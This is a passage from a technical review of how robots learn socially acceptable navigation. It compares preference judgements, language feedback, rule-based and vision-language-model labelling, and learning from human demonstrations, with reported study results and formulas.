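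The robot trained with explanations reached a reward just above 0.8, compared with about 0.6 for the robot trained on choices alone. In another run, the researchers used only explanations about safety, such as closeness to people and walls. That robot kept a strong push away from people throughout training, while the comparison robot's push gradually weakened.

These results favour asking for reasons, but the gain from 0.6 to 0.8 is in a numerical reward, and the participants didn't compare the two trained robots. Both groups answered the same number of questions, but typing a reason takes extra time, so the study doesn't show how much PREDILECT would gain per hour of human effort.

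The language model added mistakes of its own. Compared with a human who read the same explanations, GPT-4 identified the features correctly 86% of the time, the liking or disliking 77% of the time, and high or low values 80% of the time. About 12% of the features it reported were ones that the person had never mentioned. (All three accuracy figures would fit a check of just 35 items, so they are rough.)

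Misreading whether someone liked a behaviour is especially harmful because it could reward the robot for its closest approach to a person. GPT-4 most often misread comments about speed. Holk and colleagues note that many errors still agreed with the general task description in the prompt. These errors do less damage to the task, but they also mean that the model replaced the person's stated preference with a typical one.

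The method marks stretches only in the preferred clip, so if someone chooses clip B because the robot in clip A nearly hit a child, it doesn't mark the near miss. Its list of three features also gives people no way to complain that the robot drove through a conversation.

### Correcting one trajectory in words

In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a person watches a video of one trajectory instead of comparing two, and says how to improve it, for example "move farther from the stove". If a task has three features that could each go up or down, there are six possible changes, so a comment that identifies one of them can provide up to 2.6 bits of information.

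Before anyone gives feedback, the system learns from pairs of trajectories with a sentence that describes how they differ. One network turns each trajectory into a list of numbers, $\phi$, and a language model does the same for each sentence, giving $\psi$. Training lowers

$$-\log \text{sigmoid}\big(\psi^\top(\phi_B-\phi_A)\big),$$

which is small when the sentence points in the same direction as the change from A to B. The system can then add the code for "move farther from the stove" to the code of the trajectory that the person watched. The result stands for an imaginary, improved trajectory, and the Bradley–Terry model treats it as preferred to the original.

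The system also learns from what the user didn't say. Someone who mentions the stove could have asked for more speed instead, so the stove was probably the more important problem. The algorithm therefore treats the requested improvement as preferable to the ones the user could have asked for instead, which yields several comparisons from one sentence.

In a study with a real robot arm, ten people taught it to pick up a spoon while avoiding a pan. Each person answered 20 queries with sentences and 20 with comparisons, and half started with each method. Sentences scored 23.9% higher on average in a survey afterwards. They also took 11.3% less time per query, even though people had to type them, because there was only one video to watch. People also rated the arm's learned behaviour significantly higher over the session when they used sentences. But eight of the ten called comparisons convenient,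 while six said the same of sentences.

Besides the 20 sentences, the method needs data prepared in advance. For this task, the researchers had collected 321 trajectories and matched them with 496 sentences, which they had expanded with a language model. A navigation version would need similar examples for phrases such as "wait until she has passed". The preparation would be most worthwhile for a robot that has to learn the preferences of many users, since the same examples could be used for all of them.

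Supervisors' takeovers also provide labels without a separate rating session. He and colleagues collected about two hours of data on each of two robots, one wheeled and one legged, and used part of it for testing. Learning from the takeovers brought both robots' predicted paths closer to the recorded ones. The test used recorded data, so it doesn't show how passers-by would judge the difference.

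### Replacing raters with three rules

Chen and colleagues removed people from the labelling altogether. Their method, SPLC, starts from 500,000 recorded steps of a simulated robot among six pedestrians. The robot in these recordings was mediocre, with a collision in nearly a quarter of its attempts. A program draws 2,000 pairs of segments, each 15 steps long, and labels them as follows:

- If only one segment contains a collision, the other gets 0.9 and the one with the collision gets 0.1.
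- Otherwise, the segment that brought the robot closer to its goal gets about 0.7 and the other about 0.3.
- If progress is equal, both get about 0.5.

The word "about" covers a small adjustment for risky closeness. Let $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ be the shares of time that the robot spent in a pedestrian's danger zone in segments A and B. When the program has no collision to decide between them, it subtracts

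$$\alpha = 0.1\tanh\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\min}}\right)$$

from A's label and adds it to B's. Because $\alpha$ never exceeds 0.1, closeness can weaken a preference based on progress but can't reverse it. Suppose robot A advances 2.1 m and spends the whole segment in someone's danger zone, while robot B advances 2.0 m and never enters one. The program still labels A as better. Many people would surely give up 10 cm of progress to avoid that.

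The fitted reward also loses the strict priority that the rules give to collisions. A label of 0.9 corresponds to a difference of 2.2 in total reward, and a label of 0.7 to a difference of 0.85. If the model reproduced these labels exactly, better progress in three segments could outweigh one collision.

Chen and colleagues fitted a Preference Transformer to the labels and used its reward to train policies with three offline algorithms. They compared this with a hand-written reward, a reward from human labels, and a method designed for preference data that contains errors. Each policy drove 500 simulated tests, with these success rates:

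| Source of reward | IQL | CQL | TD3+BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 93.4% | 36.4% | 82.4% |
| Human labels | 93.2% | 82.6% | 62.2% |
| Error-tolerant preference method | 92.2% | 86.2% | 79.0% |
| SPLC's rules | 94.6% | 95.4% | 90.6% |

The size of the rules' advantage depends heavily on the learning algorithm. With CQL, the rules beat the human labels by nearly 13 points and the hand-written reward by 59. With IQL, the gap between the rules and the human labels was only 1.4 points, or seven runs out of 500, which could easily be chance.

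A run succeeds if the robot reaches the goal without a collision. SPLC's two main rules favour segments without collisions and segments that get closer to the goal, so its labels reward almost exactly what the test measures. Human raters may have cared about other things. With TD3+BC, the policy trained on human labels collided slightly less often than SPLC's (7.0% against 7.4%), but it ran out of time in 31% of runs. It may have been badly trained, or its raters may have favoured caution over speed, and the success rate doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

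### Do rules remove the raters' bias?

Chen and colleagues argue that annotators' subjectivity distorts the reward, especially when pedestrians move unpredictably, and that fixed rules reflect broad social norms more faithfully.

The argument about consistency is sound, because a program gives the same answer every time and so wastes no labels on random mistakes. The error-tolerant method also did better than the ordinary reward trained on human labels with two of the three algorithms. If both used the same human labels, which the paper doesn't specify, this would suggest that mistakes in those labels partly explain the ordinary reward's weaker results.

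Consistent rules can still be wrong. In the ratings that Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues collected, reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and keeping out of people's space each correlated only modestly with human scores.

The comparison with human labels is also hard to interpret because the SPLC paper doesn't report who gave the labels, how many people took part, what question they answered or how often they agreed. No one rated the trained robots either. A physical robot reached its goal past five pedestrians, which shows that the policy can work outside the simulator, but not whether the pedestrians liked how the robot moved.

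SPLC's rules are most useful where almost everyone would agree, such as on collisions. When a robot must trade arriving sooner against keeping more distance from people, a rule reflects only its author's opinion.

### Vision-language models as raters

A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, can recognise things that SPLC's three rules leave out, such as a queue or someone posing for a photograph. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) describes a general way to use one in place of a human rater. The vision-language model receives two segments and chooses one or reports no preference, and the usual Bradley–Terry model is then fitted to the answers.

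A model can also influence a robot without comparing whole trajectories. *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (2026) describes VLM-Social-Nav, which sends camera images and social instructions to a model. The model recommends a movement, and the system adds a term to a conventional planner's objective to steer the robot towards that movement.

In *From Obstacles to Etiquette*, Fang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) compared a model's choices with people's before building their system. Experts drew three or four possible paths on images from SCAND, the campus recordings HALO also used. Fifty-four people chose the path closest to how they would walk while respecting social norms, and the researchers queried the model 12 times per image. They report that the model's top two choices matched the main human choices in most cases.

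This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the text gives no agreement rate. If a match means that people's favourite path was among the model's top two, random guessing would match half the time with four paths and two-thirds of the time with three.

Fang and colleagues had GPT-4o choose paths for 4,851 training images and trained a smaller, faster model to imitate its choices and explanations. No human labelled these images. A four-legged robot used the smaller model in four staged scenes, with three trials in each. It had to keep well away from a person on a ladder, avoid passing between two people talking, stay out of a photograph and not push into a queue. The robot never entered the areas the researchers marked as off limits, while VLM-Social-Nav failed to reach its goal in time in two of the scenes.

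The results are encouraging because these are the kinds of norms that distance rules miss. But the researchers decided beforehand what the right behaviour was in each scene and used formulas to measure whether the robot followed it. They chose not to use surveys, so the test shows that the robot followed those norms, not how the people in the scenes felt. The model also receives only the current camera image. It can miss the end of a long queue, or misjudge which norm matters most when several things happen at once.

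### How well do models agree with people?

The clearest measurements come from Munje and colleagues, who asked people and AI models the same 4,968 questions about 60 short scenes. They scored each model by the average share of people who gave the same answer as the model. Because people often disagree, always giving the most common human answer would score only 0.74.

| Who or what answered | All questions | Positions | Movement over time | Social interactions |
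|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common human answer | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Hand-written rules | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| o4-mini | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Average person | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.47 |

The best model, o4-mini, agreed with people slightly more often than one person agreed with the others. Simple rules based on pedestrians' positions did slightly better than o4-mini. GPT-4o, which produced the training labels for Fang and colleagues, did poorly on questions about social interactions even when it worked through its answers step by step. Without that reasoning, its score on them was lower, at 0.35.

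These models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have come out since, so the scores are weak evidence of what a current model could do. The questions are also about what is happening in a scene rather than which behaviour is better. The two are related, though. When Munje and colleagues gave the models extra information about a scene, the models' choices of where the robot should go next moved closer to those of human operators.

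A model that matches the average person can still be less reliable than a group of people. If 20 raters each misjudge different scenes, most of their mistakes cancel out. A single model may misjudge the same kind of scene every time, and running it 20 times won't correct that.

*DAPPER* (2025) notes that, in tests with walking robots, vision-language models are also often overconfident when choosing between two videos. A false preference does more harm than a tie, because it teaches the reward model a difference that isn't there.

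A different loss function can limit the damage from wrong labels. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* recommends the mean absolute error, which is the average gap between the label and the predicted probability. If the reward model gives a label a probability of 0.001, the cross-entropy loss is 6.9, while the absolute error is just under its maximum of 1. A wrong label therefore has less influence, but so does a correct label to which the model gave a low probability.

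Small models can also serve as automated judges. *Can Causal Models Enhance Robot Navigation?* (2026) uses a small probabilistic model to estimate how competent a robot looks. When the model counted a robot as competent above an estimated probability of 0.6, its judgements agreed closely with human annotations (kappa 0.88). At stricter thresholds, agreement fell sharply for routes round corners. The model tended to give lower scores to robots that turned or paused, though a corner may require both.

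### Testing an automated rater against people

To measure agreement on the actual labelling task, five people could each judge the same 200 pairs from a dataset like SPLC's. Their 1,000 answers would cost about $210 at the rate paid in the PREDILECT study. If the program matched the majority in 80% of pairs, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points.

The developers should compare the program's rate of agreement with the raters to how often one person matches the majority of the others. They should also report agreement on pairs with a collision separately from agreement on close passes, since easy cases can hide poor agreement on hard ones. If the program and the raters agree about collisions but not about close passes, the program can label the collisions, leaving the close passes to people.

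## How does preference learning compare with learning from demonstrations?

A demonstrator shows a robot what to do, while a rater, whether a person or a program, can only judge what the robot has already done. The robot can learn from demonstrations through inverse reinforcement learning, or it can copy the actions directly, which researchers call imitation learning or *behaviour cloning*.

### Inferring costs from how people walk

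For *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues (2016) recorded four people for an hour in a room of about 11 by 8 m. The participants read and memorised newspaper articles posted around the room. At a signal they all walked to their next article, so they repeatedly had to avoid one another. This produced 81 recordings, each with the paths of everyone involved.

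The researchers describe a recording $x$ by a list of features $f(x)$, such as travel time, speed, acceleration and closeness to other people. They assume that people choose trajectories with probability

$$p_\theta(x)=\frac{1}{Z(\theta)}\,e^{-\theta^\top f(x)},$$

where $\theta$ gives the cost of one unit of each feature and $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Every extra unit of cost makes a trajectory about 2.7 times less likely.

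The algorithm looks for costs that give the model's trajectories the same average features as the recorded ones. Many distributions would satisfy this condition. The formula gives the one with the highest entropy, which adds no further assumptions about how people move, hence the name *maximum-entropy* inverse reinforcement learning. During training, each cost changes in proportion to

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[f(x)]-f_D,$$

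where $f_D$ is the average feature value in the recordings. If the model's pedestrians come closer to each other than the real ones did, the cost of closeness goes up.

In a simplified example, a pedestrian can pass someone in three ways, and closeness is $1/d^2$ for a clearance of $d$ metres.

| Path | Clearance | Closeness | Extra time | Share of recordings | Fitted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
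| Narrow | 0.5 m | 4 | 0 s | 20% | 3.39 |
| Middle | 1 m | 1 | 1 s | 70% | 2.14 |
| Wide | 2 m | 0.25 | 3 s | 10% | 4.08 |

If both costs start at zero, the model gives each path a probability of one-third. The model's average closeness is then 1.75 and its average extra time is 1.33 s, compared with 1.53 and 1 s in the recordings. Both costs therefore rise, settling at 0.85 per unit of closeness and 1.29 per second of extra time.

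The Bradley–Terry model is the same formula with only two options, using the negative cost as the score. With the costs in the table, someone choosing between the middle and narrow paths would pick the middle one with probability 0.78. Demonstrations and comparisons can therefore train the same reward, although a demonstrator picks from every trajectory they could have taken, while a rater picks from two clips.

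Real encounters have infinitely many possible trajectories, so Kretzschmar and colleagues estimate the model's averages from samples. They also treat the choice of side separately, because gradually changing a pass on the left into a pass on the right would lead to a collision partway. Their model gives each combination of sides its own probability, so it can learn a local custom of keeping to one side, or how acceptable it is to walk through a group.

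The robot computes the most likely combination of paths for itself and the people nearby, follows its own path, and replans five times a second. In one test with a robotic wheelchair, a pedestrian insisted on passing an obstacle on the side the robot had planned to use. The robot changed its plan and gave way.

The researchers also showed ten people animations of trajectories and asked whether each came from humans or an algorithm. The viewers judged 68% of the method's trajectories to be human, compared with 35% of those from the social-forces algorithm and 79% of the real human ones. The method imitates people well, but the test doesn't show whether anyone would want a robot to move this way. Kretzschmar and colleagues note that copying pedestrians may be undesirable in some applications. For those, an operator can teach the robot by steering it.

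Fahad, Chen and Guo, in *Learning How Pedestrians Navigate*, replaced the weighted sum of features with a neural network and trained it on a large public dataset of pedestrians. Unlike any form of rating, recordings like these don't require anyone to spend time teaching the robot.

### Copying a steered robot

The *Socially CompliAnt Navigation Dataset (SCAND)* is the best-known collection of steered demonstrations, and HALO's annotators later labelled it. Karnan, Nair and colleagues (2022) recorded 8.7 hours of driving in 138 trajectories, covering about 40 km. Four people, including two of the researchers, used a joystick to steer a wheeled robot and a legged one around a university campus at busy times, including two football game days. The driver walked about two metres behind the robot, so passers-by could see that someone was in charge of it. They might treat an unaccompanied robot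 differently.

The researchers trained a network to copy the drivers. It takes two seconds of laser scans and motion data, plus the route suggested by a conventional planner, move_base, and predicts the driver's path for the next ten metres and the next 20 joystick commands. Training minimises the squared difference between the network's predictions and what the driver did, so it doesn't need a reward or trial and error.

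Fourteen people then met the legged robot indoors, once while standing in its way and once while walking towards it. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave the trained robot an average of 4.39 for being considerate and 4.71 for how safe they felt. With move_base controlling it, the same robot scored 2.86 and 2.89. The differences are large for a small group, but move_base is a weak baseline because its designers never meant it to be polite.

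Minimising squared error can fail when good demonstrators disagree. Suppose half of them pass a pedestrian by turning left at 0.5 rad/s and half by turning right at the same rate. The prediction with the lowest squared error is a turn rate of zero, which sends the robot straight at the pedestrian. The pavement robots built by He and colleagues, which learned from takeovers, avoid this by using a network that first selects one of several typical manoeuvres and then refines it.

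Drivers seem to have different styles. Karnan and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of two people was driving, given ten seconds of driving on the same road, and it was right 74% of the time. They conclude that there is more than one socially acceptable way to drive. However, they tested the classifier on only four trajectories, and its inputs included the joystick commands, so it may have relied partly on how each person handles a joystick.

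A robot that copies people also has little guidance in situations they never demonstrated. *Learning social navigation from demonstrations with conditional neural processes* deals with this by detecting when a situation is unlike the training data and switching to a simple reactive controller.

### What each source can reveal

A demonstration records what a person did at every moment, including when they began to turn and how much they slowed down. A rater's answer covers a whole clip, so the reward model has to infer which moments mattered. *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* (Bıyık, 2025) explains that comparisons are easier for non-experts to give, but each one provides so little information that a robot may need many more of them. A demonstration that singles out one of 1,000 equally plausible trajectories can provide about 10 bits, while a comparison provides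 at most one, although clumsy steering reduces the demonstration's advantage.

Demonstrations can also teach things that nobody thought to ask about. The robot in *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* learned to avoid deadlocks, where two parties block each other, without being programmed to. The researchers acknowledge that this approach relies heavily on good demonstrations, and that "good" is hard to measure and varies by task.

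Preference judgements are better than demonstrations at showing how bad a behaviour is. If a demonstrator always leaves a metre of clearance, the robot can't tell whether 0.8 m would be slightly worse or intolerable. A rater who sees both clearances can say which they prefer.

Raters can only choose among the options they see. If every clip shows the robot squeezing through a doorway ahead of someone, they can pick the least rude version but can't indicate that it should have waited. The reward model might still give waiting a high score, but only by extrapolating from other answers.

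Learning from pedestrians also depends on the questionable assumption that a robot should move as a person does. Someone who brushes past a stranger can make eye contact or apologise, but a delivery robot usually can't, and people may be less forgiving of a heavy machine. Also, when a robot waits, the only loss is its owner's time.

### Do people want what they demonstrate?

The most direct evidence comes from a study of automated driving. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018), 15 students drove a simulated route, then returned later as passengers and rated four automated cars on the same driving tasks. One car replayed the student's own driving, one replayed another participant's, one drove aggressively and one drove defensively.

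The students did not know that one of the styles was their own. The researchers disguised it by changing the scenery and the order of the tasks, and by smoothing out small steering movements.

On average, the students preferred a significantly more defensive driving style than their own. They also tended to prefer the style they believed was theirs. Depending on the task, 80 to 93% gave their top rating to the car they thought drove most like them, but 46 to 67% had misidentified their own style. The style they thought was theirs correlated strongly with the one they preferred (0.86), but only modestly with how defensively they actually drove (0.40).

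If this holds more widely, a robot could copy someone's driving perfectly and still drive in a way they dislike. Asking people whether they want a robot to drive as they do wouldn't reveal the problem, because many would say yes.

The study is small, though, and its results are less uniform than the average suggests. Nine of the 15 students preferred a style other than their own in at least one task, but the other six never did. The preference for more defensive driving was significant in only two of the four tasks, and in one of the others, the students' preferred style was on average more aggressive than their own. The statistical test also treated each student's answers in different tasks as independent. Basu and colleagues point out that the study shows only which of a few available styles people liked best, not which style they would ideally want. Judgements in general have this limitation.

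Someone steering a delivery robot neither rides in it nor has to step out of its way, so the gap between what they demonstrate and what pedestrians want could be larger than it is for passengers in a car. One way to narrow the gap is to let the people affected give the demonstrations. In *Learning Human-Aware Robot Navigation from Physical Interaction via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kollmitz, Koller and colleagues, 2020), people pushed on a robot's force-sensitive shell to show how they wanted it to pass them, rather than how they would walk themselves.

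### One demonstration or a hundred clips

Very few studies compare demonstrations and judgements as ways to teach a robot the same task. The clearest comparison is in *Promptable Behaviors* (2024), by Hwang, Weihs and colleagues, but there a simulated robot searches a house for an object, with no pedestrians.

Like the café robot's policy, this one takes adjustable settings as input. The settings are five weights for saving time, taking a short path, exploring the house, looking at many objects, and safety. The researchers used different kinds of human input to try to infer suitable weights for five scenarios, such as a quiet search while a child sleeps.

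With a demonstration, the algorithm looks for the weights $w$ under which the policy would most probably have taken the same actions:

$$\min_w\; -\sum_t \log \pi(a_t\mid s_t; w).$$

The method fits the weights to comparisons using the Bradley–Terry model. The researchers also tried *group comparisons*, in which a person chooses between two sets of trajectories. The robot uses the same weights for every trajectory in a set, so the difference in style is easier to see than in a single pair of trajectories. They also asked ChatGPT to turn a written instruction into weights.

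The table shows how closely each result matched weights set by experts, measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two sets of weights have the same proportions. For some versions, five people also saw pairs of the resulting trajectories and chose the one that better suited a given scenario. The win rate is how often they chose the trajectory made for that scenario, with 50% expected by chance.

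| Human input | Trajectories driven or watched | Similarity to experts' weights | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 demonstration | 1 driven | 0.71 | 56% |
| 50 comparisons of single trajectories | 100 watched | 0.36 | 55% |
| 500 comparisons of single trajectories | 1,000 watched | 0.90 | not reported |
| 5 comparisons of groups of two | 20 watched | 0.69 | not reported |
| 25 comparisons of groups of two | 100 watched | 0.94 | 65% |
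| 2 comparisons of groups of five | 20 watched | 0.72 | not reported |
| 10 comparisons of groups of five | 100 watched | 0.86 | 59% |
| 1 written instruction | none | 0.61 | 60% |

The best result came from 25 comparisons between groups of two trajectories, which required viewing a tenth as many trajectories as 500 ordinary comparisons. Judged by similarity, one demonstration did about as well as 20 trajectories viewed in groups. With 100 trajectories, group comparisons did clearly better. The study doesn't show how five or ten demonstrations would have done. It also counts answers rather than minutes, so it doesn't show which method makes better use of someone's time.

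The similarity scores also look better than they are. Because there are five weights and none is negative, giving every objective the same weight would score at least 0.45 whatever the experts chose. The 50 ordinary comparisons therefore did worse than equal weights, which need no expert input, apparently because the fit put far too much weight on a few objectives. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations had the opposite problem, since several similar sets of weights can lead to the same trajectory.

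The written instruction had the second-highest win rate, which is surprising for a single sentence. But its weights were further from the experts' than those from the demonstration, so the two measures rank the methods differently. The participants were also acting out scenarios rather than expressing their own tastes, which removes the gap that Basu and colleagues found.

### Ranking the demonstrations

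Several methods combine preferences with demonstrations. The simplest ranks the demonstrations instead of treating them as equally good. In *SoLo T-DIRL* (Xu, Chakhachiro and colleagues, 2022), an operator steered a simulated robot through more than 100 demonstrations among simulated pedestrians. A program then ranked the demonstrations by how often nearby pedestrians suddenly changed speed or direction, relative to the length of the robot's path, with less disruptive demonstrations ranked higher.

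The training combines maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning with a Bradley–Terry loss on pairs of demonstrations. The first makes the robot's behaviour resemble the demonstrations overall, and the second raises the reward of the better demonstration in each pair, so the robot can learn from an operator's mistakes instead of copying them.

The robot trained with rankings caused 0.254 sudden changes per unit of path, compared with 0.297 for the one trained without them and 0.267 for the human operator who taught them. That is 5% fewer than the operator with rankings and 11% more without. Rankings also raised the share of demonstration pairs that the learned reward ordered correctly from 39%, which is worse than guessing, to 61%.

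These results are encouraging but somewhat circular, because the program ranked the demonstrations by the same measure the researchers used in the test. No people judged the robot either. With real pedestrians, a ranking like this could be valuable because it would come from the people the robot affects, without interrupting them with questions, though it would miss anyone who felt uncomfortable but kept walking.

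A program can also create a ranking from demonstrations that are all equally good. De Heuvel, Sethuraman and Bennewitz (2024) did this for the demonstrated style in their adjustable policy, by ranking noisier copies of a scripted path lower. With all the adjustable weight on that style, the robot's path averaged a Fréchet distance of 0.41 m from the scripted one. But the ranking adds no human judgement. It rests on the assumption that any departure from the demonstration is worse, so it can't correct a demonstrator who drives the robot too close to people.

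### Starting with demonstrations and then asking

Another approach is to use demonstrations for a first guess and comparisons to improve it. DemPref, a method from 2019, works this way, and Bıyık describes building the robot's initial belief from expert demonstrations before choosing which comparisons to ask for. By Bayes' rule, the belief about a reward $w$ becomes

$$P(w\mid \text{demonstrations, answers})\;\propto\; P(w)\,P(\text{demonstrations}\mid w)\prod_i P(\text{answer}_i\mid w).$$

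Suppose the robot can't tell whether its user wants distance or speed, and the user demonstrates a drive that is three times as likely from someone who wants distance as from someone who wants speed. The probability that the user wants distance rises from 50% to 75%. The robot then asks the user to choose between a wider path and a faster one. People who want distance choose the wider path 90% of the time, and people who want speed choose it 10% of the time. If the user picks the wider path, the probability rises to 96%. If the user picks the faster one, it drops to 25%, so a single clear answer can outweigh a misleading demonstration.

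A robot that learns from demonstrations and then asks about preferences wastes fewer questions on implausible rewards than one that only asks. Asking also lets it check whether the user meant everything they showed, which it can't do from demonstrations alone. However, careless demonstrations can make the robot too confident to ask the right question, a problem that Merker and colleagues tackled with their robot arm.

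Demonstrations can also be combined with a hand-written reward. The 2022 virtual reality study by de Heuvel and colleagues, described above, did this by adding a behaviour-cloning loss to reinforcement learning. The reward trains the robot to reach its goal and avoid collisions, while the added loss keeps its actions close to the demonstrated ones. The robot can therefore learn from collisions and situations that the demonstrations lack, and the person only has to show the style they like. Virtual reality also lets people experience the robot at full size without danger.

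*The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, a later study from the same laboratory, collected preference judgements in virtual reality, but it compared displays and did not test these judgements against demonstrations.

FAPL and HALO are also hybrids, since both use demonstrations alongside human judgements. The takeovers used by He and colleagues are a more recent example, because each correction $x^+$ is both a demonstration and a judgement against the robot's own plan $x^-$. The basic loss is

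$$L=-\log \operatorname{sigmoid}\!\big(\beta\,[\log\pi(x^+\mid s)-\log\pi(x^-\mid s)]\big),$$

which is the Bradley–Terry loss with the policy's own log-probabilities as scores and $\beta$ setting how strongly they count. He and colleagues use this loss to make the network favour the supervisor's type of manoeuvre over the rejected one. They don't push the detailed path away from the robot's original plan, because paths close to it might be perfectly good.

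The starting policy learned by imitation from large driving datasets, including 300 hours from a fleet of 281 steered robots. The later tuning used about 13,000 frames of corrections, less than a thousandth of the 19 million frames in the fleet data. Some of these corrections came from a planning program in simulation. Tuning reduced the intervention rate by 40% compared with the imitation-only policy.

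This is good evidence that a few well-placed corrections can improve a policy trained on a huge number of demonstrations. It doesn't show that a policy learns more from judgements than from demonstrations, because the tuned policy had extra data, including examples from the robot it would control. Training the policy only to copy the supervisors' corrections might have produced part of the gain.

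### What a fair comparison would require

Recent studies tend to add judgements to demonstrations rather than test one against the other. A direct test would need to give both methods the same amount of human time. In an hour, a person could make about 75 comparisons at the pace of the virtual reality study of displays. At 30 seconds each, as for FAPL, they could give at most 120 keyboard demonstrations, and fewer if they needed time to practise. *Promptable Behaviors* has a very different ratio, with one demonstration to 50 comparisons.

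One group of people could therefore spend an hour steering a simulated robot, a second could spend an hour comparing clips, and a third could spend half an hour on each. Random assignment would keep the groups similar. The clips should come from the robot's own practice. If researchers steer the robot to produce better clips, as they did for FAPL, that time should count too. Another robot could learn from existing recordings of pedestrians, which would take none of the participants' time.

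All the robots should use the same network, sensors, simulator and amount of practice. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning could fit a reward to the demonstrations, and a Bradley–Terry model could fit one to the comparisons. The same reinforcement learning algorithm could then train a policy on each reward. Since good demonstrations contain no collisions, every robot should receive the same hand-written collision penalty. Otherwise the test would mostly measure which robot had learned not to crash. Training several policies for each method would show how much of any difference is due to chance.

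People who taught none of the robots should then judge them without knowing which method each one used. Some should walk near the physical robot and others should watch recordings, all in situations that did not appear in training. The study would need about 194 independent judgements to have an 80% chance of detecting a 60–40 preference between two robots, or 85 for a 65–35 preference. In-person tests in this literature usually involve about ten participants, which is too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

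The question put to the judges could also favour one method. If the new judges compare clips exactly as the raters did, the robot trained on comparisons has an advantage, because it was trained to do well on that test. The researchers should also measure how often passers-by have to slow down or step aside, and how long the robot takes to reach its goal.

Finally, the people who steered the robot could judge the policy trained on their own driving, without knowing it was theirs. If they preferred a policy trained on other people's comparisons, the gap that Basu and colleagues found among car passengers would also apply to people sharing a corridor with a robot.
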